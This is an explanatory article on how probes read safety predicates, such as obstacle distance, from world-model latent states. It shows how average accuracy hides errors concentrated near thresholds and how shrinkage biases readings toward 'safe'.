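# Average probe accuracy and error near safety thresholds in learned world models

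## What is a safety predicate, and how is it read from a learned latent state?

In robotics and reinforcement learning, a world model is a neural network that condenses what a machine observes into a vector of numbers and predicts how that vector changes when the machine acts. A robot can use the model to predict the results of a sequence of actions before it moves. Researchers call the vector the latent state, or z. No single number in z is the distance to the wall or the speed of the arm, so to check a safety condition, engineers train a second, much smaller decoder on z. This decoder, called a probe, returns either the distance itself or a label of "safe" or "unsafe". Engineers usually judge the probe by the share of test cases it gets right. That average can be very high even when the probe is close to guessing near the safety limit, because its errors are concentrated there.

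### Encoder, latent state and latent dynamics

In a world model, the encoder produces the latent state, and the predictor, also called the latent dynamics, carries it forward in time. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small world model with 15 million parameters. Its encoder takes a camera frame o_t and returns a latent state of 192 numbers, z_t = enc(o_t). Its predictor takes z_t and an action a_t and returns an estimate of the next latent state, ẑ_{t+1} = pred(z_t, a_t). Feeding each estimate back into the predictor gives an imagined trajectory several steps long without further images.

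Maes and colleagues trained both parts only on recorded frames and actions. One term of the training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual next latent state. A second term keeps the latent states spread out, because prediction would be trivial if the encoder mapped every image to the same vector. Neither term includes distances, speeds or danger, so z holds information about them only as a by-product of learning to predict.

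Many other encoders take in a history of observations and past actions, because a single frame shows where a pole is but not how fast it is falling. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) uses this form for its general definition. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) treats the latent state as a learned statistic of that history, which need not equal the physical state and whose adequacy depends on the question. For example, a latent state that is good enough for finding a path across a room may be too coarse for staying a few inches away from the furniture.

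### The predicate and its boundary

A safety predicate is a yes-or-no condition on the true state of the world. Usually it compares a quantity q with a threshold τ, and the state is unsafe when q < τ. Take a mobile robot that must keep at least 0.30 m away from obstacles: q is the distance to the nearest obstacle and τ = 0.30 m. The boundary is the set of all states in which q = τ. The signed distance to the boundary is

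m = q − τ,

which is positive on the safe side and negative on the unsafe side. With an obstacle at 0.42 m the robot has m = +0.12 m, and with one at 0.27 m it has m = −0.03 m. These are metres in the room. The distance between two latent vectors is a different thing, and nothing in the definition ties the one to the other.

Real safety conditions differ slightly from this pattern. In *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm must keep its gripper below 9 cm once it has grasped a cube. Greater heights are unsafe, so m is 9 cm minus the height. In another task, the constraint on an arm's second joint has limits at −2.88 and −2.45 radians, so the boundary has two parts.

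*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) counts a block as fallen when it leans to within 1 radian of the ground plane, which is again a threshold on a measurable angle. Failure is harder to define in the paper's hardware task, where a robot arm must handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A person can see whether any have spilled, so the predicate exists, but there is no convenient quantity q from which to subtract a threshold τ.

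### Two kinds of probe

If q is measurable, an engineer can train a regression probe to predict it from z, then apply the threshold τ, labeling the state "unsafe" if the prediction q̂ is below τ. The world model stays frozen while the probe trains, so the probe can use only information already in the latent state.

The probes in *LeWorldModel* are of this kind, though Maes and colleagues built them to find out which physical quantities the latent state contains and applied no safety threshold. One of their test environments is Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block across a plane. For each quantity, they fitted a linear probe, which returns a weighted sum of the latent entries, and a small multilayer network, which can also recover information encoded nonlinearly. For the agent's location, the linear probe had a correlation of 0.974 with the true values and a mean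 squared error of 0.052, while the multilayer probe had a correlation of 0.998 and an error of 0.004. The errors appear to be measured in standard deviations of each quantity, since the mean squared errors are almost exactly one minus the squared correlation (1 − 0.974² = 0.051).

Some quantities are harder to recover than others. In a simulated task where a robot arm moves a cube, the multilayer probe recovered the position of the arm's tip with a correlation of 0.998, but the tip's rotation with only 0.213 and the joint velocities with 0.386. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found a smaller gap between positions and velocities in three families of world models, on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Their probes' errors were mostly 0–7% of the error of a control with shuffled targets for positions, and 3–22% for velocities. Predicates about position therefore start from more accurate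 estimates than predicates about velocity.

Such a probe is easily turned into a safety check. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, point out that a planner can apply a position decoder to imagined latent states and penalise plans that lead to collisions. The closest published counterpart to the mobile robot above is *LCLA* (2026), which reports linear probes for the minimum obstacle distance in a navigation policy rather than a world model. Linear probes explained 98.9% of the variation in that distance from the latent of a teacher with privileged information, but almost none from the predicted latent that stands in for it. The actions computed from the two latents still agreed on the steering direction 84.3% of the time, so decent steering is weak evidence that a simple probe can recover the distance.

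The alternative is a classifier probe, which learns the yes-or-no answer directly from labelled examples. This is how Nakamura and colleagues dealt with the Skittles. They collected 1,300 recorded trajectories, labelled the frames by hand for visible spills, and then trained a small network ℓ(z) on the latent states of a finished world model. A positive score means "safe" and a negative one "unsafe". The loss is

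mean over safe examples of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + mean over unsafe examples of max(0, δ + ℓ(z)),

where δ is a small positive constant. It pushes safe examples above +δ and unsafe ones below −δ. Once an example is past that mark it contributes nothing more, so nothing in training makes the score grow in step with the distance from the boundary. A score of 0.8 need not be twice as far from a spill as a score of 0.4. (In their simulated tasks Nakamura and colleagues trained the classifier together with the world model, so there it also shaped the latent state and was not a probe in the strict sense.)

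An engineer can choose a classifier even when q is known. Nath and colleagues sampled robot configurations in simulation, labelled each one with the exact rule and rendered it as an image, then trained a classifier on the frozen encoder's output. The labels record which side of the 9 cm threshold the gripper was on, but not how far it was from the threshold.

Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026), in *ContactGuard*, point a classifier probe at the future. Half a second before a robot's gripper is due to close on an object, their world model rolls the latent state forward 30 steps under the planned actions, to a moment half a second after closure. A linear probe turns the predicted latent state into a probability of failure,

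P(fail) = σ(w·ẑ + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights w and b come from a labelled set of roughly 250 grasp attempts per task. If the probability exceeds a cutoff, the robot aborts before it touches anything. The cutoff is a probability, not a distance, and the value that Zheng and colleagues selected on validation data ranges from 0.022 for grasping a box to 0.613 for a towel. A probe that works on ẑ also has two sources of error, its own and the predictor's.

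### What a filter or a proof does with the answer

A safety filter sits between the planner and the motors. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives the general form. The planner proposes an action, and the filter scores it from the latent state. The robot then either carries out the action or switches to a backup policy, a controller meant to keep it out of danger. If the filter wrongly accepts an action, the robot executes it without switching to the backup policy.

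Nakamura and colleagues add a step between the classifier and the filter, because their classifier detects a failure only once it is visible, which is too late. From the classifier's output ℓ(z), they compute a value function V(z), which estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure if it acts as well as possible from now on. In one recorded sequence, V turned negative at step 14, as two blocks began to tip, and the classifier turned negative at step 28, when they had fallen over. V is still a number with a threshold at zero, and if the classifier mislabels an unsafe region as safe, V can have the same error.

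A mathematical proof uses the reading in a stricter way. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, define a safety certificate as a function of the latent state that never overstates true safety. Write m̂(z) for the signed distance as read from the latent state, that is, q̂ − τ. The condition is then

m̂(z) ≤ m for every state the system can reach.

A proof about the latent dynamics may establish that m̂(z) never drops below zero. If m̂ ≤ m also holds, then m ≥ 0, so the conclusion applies to the physical robot. Suppose the obstacle is at 0.27 m, inside the 0.30 m threshold, but the probe reads 0.33 m. Then m̂ = +0.03 while m = −0.03, and the robot is too close even if the proof is correct. If the probe instead reads 0.27 m for an obstacle at 0.33 m, the inequality still holds and the error only causes an unnecessary detour.

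Published guarantees have this dependence. The theorem of Nath and colleagues gives a region that contains the latent states with a chosen probability, and their planner keeps that region where a learned checker scores it as safe. Because the checker can be wrong, they adjust its threshold on held-out violations using conformal calibration. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfect solution for their filter would give assurance only with respect to the robot's "representation of the world", and they claim no formal guarantee for the version they built.

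### Measures of error, and a running example

A probe's average accuracy is the share of test states that it classifies correctly as safe or unsafe. A false-safe error occurs when the probe classifies an unsafe state as safe, and a false-unsafe error occurs when it classifies a safe state as unsafe.

Zheng and colleagues tested *ContactGuard* on 200 live grasps, of which 94 failed. The probe missed 12 of those failures (false-safe) and flagged 13 of the 106 good grasps (false-unsafe), for an average accuracy of 87.5%. The team could count the false-unsafe errors because the robot paused for five seconds with its gripper open after each abort signal and then continued, which showed how the grasp would have ended.

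Nakamura and colleagues report errors as shares of all states, which makes false-safe errors look rarer than they are among unsafe states. In a simulated driving task, their value function made false-safe errors on 0.3% of all states and false-unsafe errors on 2.1%. About 22% of the states were unsafe, so it misclassified about 1.4% of the unsafe states as safe. A comparison method with access to the car's true position made false-safe errors on 1.1% of all states and false-unsafe errors on 0.8%. Its average accuracy was slightly higher, at 98.0% against 97.6%, but it made more than three times as many false-safe errors.

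Regression probes have measures of their own. The root-mean-square error, RMSE, is the square root of the average of (q̂ − q)², and it has the same unit as q. The coefficient of determination, R², sets the squared error against the spread of the true values:

R² = 1 − Σ(q̂ − q)² / Σ(q − q̄)²,

where q̄ is the mean of q over the test set. A perfect probe has R² = 1, and one that always answers with the mean has R² = 0. Correlation is more forgiving than either measure, because a constant offset or a wrong scale leaves it unchanged. On the agent's location in Push-T, a linear probe on a rival world model, DINO-WM, had a correlation of 0.977, marginally better than *LeWorldModel*'s, and a squared error 36 times as large. An offset of that sort moves the point at which the reading crosses τ.

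The mobile robot serves as a running example, with invented numbers. It is unsafe when an obstacle is closer than 0.30 m. The distances in its test set are spread evenly from 0 to 5 m. A regression probe reads the distance with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.05 m at every distance, so about two in three readings fall within 0.05 m of the true distance.

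The RMSE is then 0.05 m and R² is 0.9988. R² is this high partly because the test range is wide. If the same probe were tested only on distances from 0 to 1 m, R² would be 0.97, even though its readings would be just as accurate. The range also affects average accuracy. Only 6% of the test states are unsafe, so a "probe" that ignored z and always answered "safe" would be right 94% of the time.

An error of 5 cm is in line with published probes. If the figures in *LeWorldModel* are in standard deviations, scaling its multilayer probes' errors to this 5 m range gives an RMSE of about 5 cm based on the probe for the block's location and about 9 cm based on the one for the agent's.

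## Why do a probe's mistakes gather at the threshold?

A regression probe can misread the distance in every test state and still give the correct value for the safety predicate almost every time. Suppose it reads every distance 4 cm too low. An obstacle at 3 m is read as 2.96 m, which is still "safe". An obstacle at 0.32 m is read as 0.28 m, which changes the result to "unsafe". The error is the same in both states, but it changes the result only near the threshold.

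### When an error changes the answer

Write the probe's reading as q̂ = q + e, where e is its error. Subtracting τ from both sides gives

m̂ = m + e.

The answer is wrong when m̂ and m lie on opposite sides of zero, which requires the error e to point toward the boundary and exceed |m| in size. An error that points away from the boundary never makes the answer wrong. For example, if an obstacle is at 0.35 m and the probe reads 2.50 m, the estimate is far off but the answer is still correct.

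If e is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the chance of a wrong answer at signed distance m is

P(wrong | m) = Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below a given value. The mobile robot's probe has σ = 5 cm. Its chance of a wrong answer is 50% at the boundary, 15.9% at 5 cm from it, 2.3% at 10 cm and 0.13% at 15 cm. A better probe has a smaller σ, which narrows the region where it is close to guessing. At the boundary itself the chance stays at 50%, however good the probe is.

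The same pattern appears outside robotics and neural networks. *Bayesian models for missing and misclassified variables using integrated nested Laplace approximations* (2024) derives the same normal-curve form for any yes-or-no variable made by cutting a noisy measurement at a threshold, such as a medical test based on the concentration of a blood marker. In manufacturing, a customer may approve a production process if its estimated capability score exceeds a fixed value. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) points out that the chances of false acceptance and false rejection then vary continuously with the true score, so the rule has no single error rate. *Classification testing* (2026), which covers sorting statistical estimates into categories such as "negligible" and "substantial", proves that the chance of misclassifying a negligible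 effect approaches its maximum as the true value nears the edge of the category.

A classifier probe outputs a score rather than a measurement in metres, but noise can likewise push that score across the cutoff and flip the answer.

### From single states to average accuracy

To get the error over a whole test set, weight the chance of a wrong answer at each signed distance by p(m), the density of test states there:

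total error = ∫ p(m) · Φ(−|m|/σ) dm.

Beyond about 3σ the second factor is almost zero, so only the states within 15 cm of the boundary contribute much. If the density is roughly constant over that short stretch, p(0) can come out of the integral. What remains is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ, which gives

total error ≈ p(0) · σ · 0.80.

The factor 0.80σ is the mean absolute error when the errors are Gaussian. For errors of any other shape, the total is still the density at the boundary times the mean absolute error, provided that the errors follow the same distribution on both sides. This holds even if the density rises steadily across the boundary, as long as the errors are symmetric, because the extra mistakes on one side offset the shortfall on the other.

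In the running example, the test distances are spread evenly over 5 m, so p(0) is 0.2 per metre. The total error is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.008. The probe is wrong on 0.8% of the test states, and its average accuracy is 99.2%. Those mistakes are distributed as follows:

| Distance from the boundary | Share of test states | Error rate there | Share of all mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 cm | 2% | 31.6% | 79% |
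| 5–10 cm | 2% | 7.5% | 19% |
| 10–15 cm | 2% | 0.8% | 2% |
| over 15 cm | 94% | 0.0008% | 0.1% |

The band within 5 cm of the boundary contains one in fifty test states and almost four-fifths of the probe's mistakes. The probe is practically perfect far from the boundary, and its average accuracy is also practically perfect because nearly all the test states are there.

Half of the mistakes are false-safe errors, about 0.4% of all test states. But only 6% of the test states are unsafe, so the probe misclassifies about 6.7% of the unsafe states as safe.

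A constant offset would make the probe miss many more unsafe states, with little effect on its average accuracy. If the same probe also overestimates every distance by 5 cm, the point at which it is equally likely to call a state safe or unsafe moves from 0.30 m to 0.25 m. Average accuracy drops only from 99.2% to 98.8%, but the share of unsafe states that the probe calls safe rises from 6.7% to 18%.

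Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018), in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, found the same concentration in trained classifiers. They trained neural networks on six simulated systems, including a quadcopter and a pendulum on a cart, to decide whether each system could reach an unsafe state within a time limit. The networks received the true state rather than a latent one, and the best had accuracies between 99.25% and 99.98%. Phan and colleagues then used a genetic algorithm to search for false-safe errors. It found them at the classifiers' decision boundaries, initially by the hundreds or thousands in three of the systems. For those three, the search found no more errors after five to ten rounds of retraining on the ones it had found. For a model of a car's powertrain, the search still found about 70 new errors per round, and after 150 rounds false-safe errors had fallen only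 from 0.33% to 0.15% of test states.

### The same probe on a different test set

The formula for total error includes σ, which depends on the probe, and p(0), which depends on the test set. If the robot's probe is tested on states spread evenly within 25 cm of the boundary, p(0) becomes 2 per metre, which gives an error of 8% and an accuracy of 92%. If it is tested in a large hall, with distances spread evenly from 0 to 20 m, the accuracy is 99.8%. The probe's chance of a wrong answer at any given distance is the same in all of these tests.

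Adding easy states raises the accuracy without changing the probe. The hall adds only safe states, far from any obstacle, so the probe still classifies 6.7% of the unsafe states as safe.

The effect can reverse a comparison between probes. A second probe with errors half as large (σ = 2.5 cm), tested on distances from 0 to 1 m, is wrong on 2% of states. Its 98% accuracy looks worse than the first probe's 99.2%, even though it is more accurate at every distance.

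Randomly drawn test states tend to be easy, for a geometric reason that Zhu and Estep (2026) explain for computer models of engineering systems in *An efficient, accurate, and interpretable machine learning method*. The system fails if some output reaches a critical value. The boundary between failure and success is a thin surface in the space of inputs, so many random points land far from it and give little information about where it is. Zhu and Estep instead trained classifiers on points chosen to cluster near the boundary. On four test problems, with training sets of 40 to 200 points, these classifiers were almost always more accurate on average than ones trained on the same number of random points, often by a wide margin when the training set was small.

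Testing on the states that a system actually visits can raise or lower the measured accuracy. Phan and colleagues used random exploration from the usual starting conditions to estimate which states their simulated systems would visit, then tested new classifiers on those states. For the powertrain, the error fell from 3.32% on evenly sampled states to zero, which they attributed to the visited states being easy to classify. For a cruise controller, it rose from 0.05% to 0.86%. They had also replaced half of the training data with visited states, so the different test set may not explain all of the change.

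### Why controllers and planners end up near the boundary

Random exploration is not directed toward safety limits, but a planner searching for the fastest or most efficient route often approaches them because better routes lie beyond them.

Suppose the mobile robot starts 2 m from the centre of a round pillar with a radius of 0.5 m and must reach the point 2 m from the centre on the opposite side. The shortest path that keeps the required 0.30 m of clearance runs straight to the edge of the forbidden zone, follows that edge for 0.66 m, and leaves in a straight line. Of its 4.32 m length, 29% lies within 5 cm of the boundary, compared with 2% of the states in the original test set. If the probe reads the distance at evenly spaced points along this path, it gives the wrong answer at 13% of them, compared with 0.8% in the test. All of these errors are false-unsafe, because the path never enters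 the forbidden zone. If a planner relied on the probe to draw the path, there would also be false-safe errors.

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result of this kind for policies that earn reward and must keep their expected total cost within a budget. They show that if every policy with the highest possible reward breaks the budget, then every best policy within the budget uses all of it. If a best permitted policy stayed below the budget, mixing in a little of a forbidden policy with higher reward would raise the reward and still keep the cost within the budget, so the original policy could not have been the best. Because the budget applies to an average over whole trajectories, the theorem does not imply that the robot sits at q = τ in each state, although the pillar example shows how a limit on the state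 can have a similar effect. Fan and colleagues also note that standard training methods often stop short of the budget, so a trained policy may stay further from the limit than an optimal one would.

Safety filters are another reason, because they can keep a system near the threshold. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) describes an aircraft control filter that leaves the controller's commands alone well inside the safe set and starts to change them near the boundary. A filter of this type most needs a correct answer where a probe is least reliable. *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) proves that when such a filter is active, the system can come to rest only on the boundary of a constraint. It can stop there because the filter's correction can cancel the controller's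 push toward its goal. *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (2026) cites earlier proofs that filters can create such resting points even when the controller alone would have brought the system safely to its target.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) measures how often trained policies come near a safety boundary. Its method learns a score for whether a simulated robot can still avoid a violation. Negative scores mean that it can, and the boundary is at zero. Over 20 test episodes, 39.2% of the states that a hopping robot visited scored −0.1 or above, so they were close to the boundary or past it. For a drone, the figure was 22.2%. The policies therefore spent much of their time near the estimated limit, but it is unclear how unusual that was, because the scores have no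 physical unit and there is no matching figure for the training data.

The same experiments also tested a closely related score for actions against what happened later in each episode. In the three tasks where violations occurred, the action had an acceptable score in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that were followed by a violation. Later actions, rather than a wrong score, may have caused some of those violations.

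A planner can also select for the probe's mistakes. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose the planner considers ten plans that would each bring the robot to 0.25 m from an obstacle, 5 cm inside the limit. The probe has a 15.9% chance of passing any one of them as safe. If its errors on the ten plans are independent, it has an 82% chance of passing at least one. If that plan is also the quickest, the planner will choose it. Errors on similar plans are likely to be correlated, which lowers that chance, but a planner usually compares far more than ten plans.

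### The margin condition

Statisticians have a standard way to describe how many cases lie near a boundary. Mammen and Tsybakov (1999), in *Smooth Discrimination Analysis*, introduced a condition of this type to work out how fast a classifier can improve with more data. The usual names for it are the margin condition and the low-noise condition. In words, the share of cases within a distance t of the boundary must shrink at least as fast as some power of t. Using signed distance, this is

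P(0 < |m| ≤ t) ≤ C · t^α for every t > 0,

where C and α are constants. The larger α is, the emptier the neighbourhood of the boundary.

The original versions of this argument measure closeness differently. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, use the distance between 1/2 and the probability that a case belongs to the first of two classes. The argument also works for a distance in metres, because it requires only a quantity, an estimate of it and a threshold.

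In the running example, the share of states within t of the boundary is at most 0.4t, so C = 0.4 per metre and α = 1. Mammen and Tsybakov treat α = 1 as the ordinary case. It arises when the density of cases near the boundary is bounded and the quantity that defines the boundary crosses it with a non-zero slope. If the slope is zero at the boundary but the curvature is not, α drops to 1/2.

On the path around the pillar, for example, the robot approaches the forbidden zone along a tangent, so its distance from the boundary changes more and more slowly as it gets close, and the share of the approach within t of the boundary shrinks only like √t. The condition excludes the stretch where the robot follows the edge exactly, with m = 0. That exclusion makes sense for Audibert and Tsybakov, because neither answer is better when the probability is exactly 1/2, but there is a right answer for a robot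 at exactly 0.30 m, and the probe gets it wrong half the time.

What the condition implies for a probe follows from the first step of the derivation. A regression probe with a threshold is what statisticians call a plug-in rule: estimate a quantity, then compare the estimate with a cutoff. Such a rule can be wrong only where |m| ≤ |q̂ − q|. If the reading is never off by more than ε, all the mistakes lie within ε of the boundary, and so (leaving aside states exactly on it)

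share of wrong answers ≤ C · ε^α.

If the robot's probe reading were never off by more than 5 cm, the probe would make mistakes on at most 2% of the test states. Halving ε would halve that limit. With α = 1/2, halving ε would reduce it by only 29%, so improving the probe lowers the limit less when states are concentrated near the boundary.

Audibert and Tsybakov proved that a plug-in rule, which estimates a whole function and then compares it with a threshold, can approach the best possible error rate faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, if the function is smooth enough and the margin condition holds. Mammen and Tsybakov had believed that plug-in rules were at a disadvantage because estimating a whole function is harder than finding where it crosses a threshold. The proof shows that this is not so in general, so the difficulty of estimating the function is not a general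 reason to prefer a classifier probe to a regression probe.

The most favourable case is an empty corridor around the boundary, where no test states lie. The probe can then misclassify a state only if its estimate is off by more than the distance from the boundary to the nearest states. For the robot, deleting every test state within 15 cm of the boundary would raise the probe's accuracy from 99.2% to more than 99.999%. Removing ambiguous examples from a test set, perhaps because they are hard to label, creates a corridor like this in the data, but the robot will still meet the missing states when it drives.

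All of these limits depend on the largest error, while researchers usually report an average such as the RMSE. Audibert and Tsybakov also derive a bound from the mean squared error, but it is weaker, and they call it the wrong tool for analysing plug-in rules under the margin condition. In the running example, a probe could be exact more than 27 cm from the boundary and, closer in, always return a value just on the wrong side of the threshold. It would have an RMSE of 5 cm and an R² of 0.9988, the same as the Gaussian probe, but it would be wrong on 10.6% of the test states and classify 89% of the unsafe ones as safe. A real probe is unlikely to behave this way, but the RMSE alone cannot rule it out.

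## Is the probe's reading itself worse near the threshold?

So far, the mobile robot's probe has had an unbiased error of 5 cm at every distance. Trained probes are often less accurate near a safety limit. Least-squares training pulls unusual readings toward the average, training sets tend to contain few dangerous states, and yes-or-no labels don't record distance. Errors near the limit can therefore be larger than the average error, and they often lean toward "safe".

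### Shrinkage toward the average distance

A regression probe usually learns by minimising mean squared error. If z records the distance only imprecisely, the reading with the smallest expected error lies between the distance z indicates and the average distance in the training set. The probe therefore overestimates short distances and underestimates long ones. Statisticians call this shrinkage, or regression to the mean.

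Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, derive the size of the effect for linear least squares. Among states with the same true distance q, the average reading is

E[q̂ | q] = μ + R²(q − μ),

where μ is the mean distance in the training set. The derivation assumes that the average input at a given q moves along a straight line as q changes, which holds if the inputs and q are jointly Gaussian. At the threshold, the probe then overestimates the distance by (1 − R²)(μ − τ) on average.

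With a single threshold, shrinkage pulls readings near the threshold toward "safe" whenever the average training value, μ, is itself safe. The robot's distances average 2.5 m, well above the 0.30 m threshold, so shrinkage makes nearby obstacles look further away. If the limit were a maximum speed, shrinkage would make high speeds look lower, which is also an error toward "safe".

For the robot's original probe, with its R² of 0.9988, the overestimate at 0.30 m would be less than 3 mm. Now take a second probe with R² = 0.95, which many engineers would still consider good. The distances have a mean of 2.5 m and a standard deviation of 1.44 m, so the RMSE is 1.44 × √0.05 = 0.32 m, more than the threshold itself. The average reading at the boundary is

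2.5 + 0.95 × (0.30 − 2.5) = 0.41 m,

an overestimate of 0.11 m. Around that average, the readings have a standard deviation of 0.31 m. At the boundary, the probe answers "safe" 64% of the time instead of 50%. When the robot is touching an obstacle, the probe still answers "safe" 29% of the time.

The same calculation for other values of R² gives:

| R² | RMSE | Average overestimate at 0.30 m | Unsafe states called safe |
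|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.14 m | 0.02 m | 23% |
| 0.95 | 0.32 m | 0.11 m | 46% |
| 0.85 | 0.56 m | 0.33 m | 65% |

At R² = 0.85, the average reading is above the threshold even at a true distance of zero. The probe with R² = 0.95 has an average accuracy of 95.6%, hardly better than the 94% from always answering "safe".

These figures are approximate because the robot's distances are spread evenly rather than in a bell curve. For any fully trained least-squares probe, the best straight line through a plot of readings against true distances has slope R², but the average reading at a given distance can lie off that line. Suppose z contains the distance plus Gaussian noise, and a flexible probe estimates the distance as accurately as z allows. It shrinks its readings very little in the middle of the range and much more at the ends, because it has learned that no distance is below 0 m or above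 5 m. With the same R² of 0.95, it would overestimate the distance at the boundary by about 0.16 m.

A common check for bias, which groups test states by the probe's reading, would miss this bias. In the Gaussian case, the states that the probe reads as 0.41 m have an average true distance of 0.41 m, so the probe looks unbiased. The bias appears only when the states are grouped by true distance. Lee and Chen make the same distinction for least-squares errors, which average zero for given inputs but not for a given outcome.

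A larger network or more data does not remove the bias if the noise is in the probe's input. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, tested this on a deliberately simple task, predicting y = 2x from a noisy measurement of x. Theory gives the slope of predictions against true values as

1 / (1 + (σ_x/σ_range)²),

where σ_x is the standard deviation of the noise and σ_range that of the true values. A network with two hidden layers followed this curve just as linear regression did. Its slope was about 0.9 when the true values varied three times as much as the noise, and 0.5 when the two were equal. Penalising large weights made no difference. Ting adds that perfect labels and perfectly balanced training data would not cure the problem either.

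If the shrinkage is known, an engineer can correct for it. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025), which deals with wealth estimates from satellite images, does this by fitting a line q̂ = kq + m on held-out cases and inverting it. For the second probe, the corrected reading would be (q̂ − 0.125)/0.95. This removes the 0.11 m overestimate and lowers the share of unsafe states that the probe calls safe from 46% to 33%. However, it also amplifies the noise, so RMSE rises from 0.323 to 0.331 m and average accuracy falls from 95.6% to 95.4%. An engineer who compared the two versions on either average would therefore choose the uncorrected one, even though it misses more unsafe states.

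Other methods make the correction during training. Lee and Chen fit a linear model under the constraint that the line of predictions against true values has slope 1 and passes through the origin. Ting estimates the noise-free inputs together with the network's weights. This works best when the noise is less than about half the spread of the data, and it requires the size of the noise as an input. Astronomers can get that figure from their instruments, but there is no equivalent specification for a latent state.

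### Few examples near the threshold

Dangerous states can be very rare in training data. In *A Physics-Informed Collision Learning Framework for Collaborative Robot Motion Generation*, Cai and Liu (2026) sampled the joint angles of two neighbouring robot arms uniformly. The arms overlapped or were within 5 cm of each other in only 0.64% of configurations. In a training set of 100,000 configurations, that is about 640 examples of the situations where an accurate distance matters most.

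*Neural Collision Detection for Multi-arm Laparoscopy Surgical Robots Through Learning-from-Simulation* (Ghiasi, Roshanfar and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that predicts the minimum distance between the centre lines of two robot arms. Its inputs are eight joint angles, so it is not a probe on a latent state. A predicted distance below 200 mm triggers a warning. The arms have a radius of about 75 mm, so their surfaces touch when the centre lines are about 150 mm apart, and the threshold leaves about 50 mm in which to stop.

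The team trained its first network on 75,655 random simulated configurations, few of which were near-collisions. In an early version of the paper, the team reported an R² of 0.85 and judged the network good enough for real-time collision warning. According to the current version, that network detected none of the collisions at the 200 mm threshold.

Ghiasi and colleagues then added configurations close to collision, weighted the training toward them and extended the network's output range. On held-out simulated configurations, the retrained network has an R² of 0.940 and a mean absolute error of 28.7 mm. It caught 302 of the 304 cases under 200 mm and raised 19 false alarms. (The four reported counts add up to 7,682, but the validation set has 7,382 cases. A misprint in the number of correct "safe" answers would explain the difference without affecting the 302 out of 304.)

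Only about 4% of those validation cases are under 200 mm, so a network that always predicted "safe" would have an average accuracy of about 96%. Both networks take eight joint angles as input, so missing inputs alone cannot explain why the first one failed. But the team changed the data, the weighting and the output range together, so their effects cannot be separated from these results.

The results on physical arms warrant much less confidence. The team put two real arms into ten configurations and measured the distances with a tracked pointer. In five configurations the measured distance was below 200 mm, ranging from 110 to 178 mm, but the network predicted 662 to 704 mm. The widest of these five gaps had the lowest prediction, so the predictions were of no use even for ranking the close cases. The table comparing measurements with predictions gives a mean relative error of 4.94%, which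 excludes these five configurations. Including them would raise the mean to about 200%.

The paper does not make clear which network produced these readings, but it was probably the first one. The early version gives that network's mean absolute error as 282.2 mm, which is exactly the average error over the table's ten rows. If so, the paper contains no test of the retrained network on real arms. The R² of 0.85 must come from other data, because R² on these ten rows would be negative, meaning the readings are worse than always predicting the mean.

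The measured distances are also in doubt, because another table in the paper lists different values for several of the same configurations, such as 64 mm instead of 642 mm for the third. If that table is right, nine of the ten configurations were under 200 mm, and the network's estimate was at least 469 mm for every one of them. Even the geometric calculation that the network is meant to reproduce differed from the measurements by 73 mm on average. In one configuration, the calculated distance was 191 mm and the pointer measurement was 305 mm, which are on opposite sides of the threshold.

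Machine learning researchers call the general problem imbalanced regression, which means predicting a continuous quantity when some of its values are rare in the training data. In *Balanced Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Imbalanced Regression*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that a model with ordinary training estimated depth from images with an RMSE of 0.59 m at depths with plentiful training data and 2.12 m at depths with little. The test set had equal numbers of pixels at each depth. For estimating age from photographs in one dataset, the mean absolute error was 6.0 years at common ages and 10.7 years at rare ones. Some of these gaps may exist because rare depths and ages are harder to judge regardless of how much training data there is.

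The usual remedy is to give rare examples more weight. For depth, weighting each example by the inverse square root of its frequency lowered the error at rare depths from 2.12 to 1.91 m. Liu and colleagues lowered it further, to 1.71 m, by also looking for network weights that can change slightly without much harm to the predictions of either rare or common values. The error at common depths rose from 0.59 to 0.73 m.

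*Mind the Long Tail* (2026) found a similar trade-off in predicting delays in business processes. The method that did best on rare values did significantly worse than ordinary training on common ones. On rare values, errors were often larger than those of a baseline that always predicts the median.

A probe can learn about 0.30 m from examples at 0.28 and 0.33 m, so whether 0.30 m counts as rare depends more on the number of examples nearby than on the number at exactly 0.30 m. *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression* (2021) demonstrated this with two image datasets cut down to the same label frequencies. Errors followed the frequencies when the labels were separate categories, but had a very different pattern when the labels were ages. The paper therefore smooths the frequencies across neighbouring values before compensating for them. *Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression* (2022)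 instead builds the distribution of training labels into the squared-error loss, to stop a model from favouring common values.

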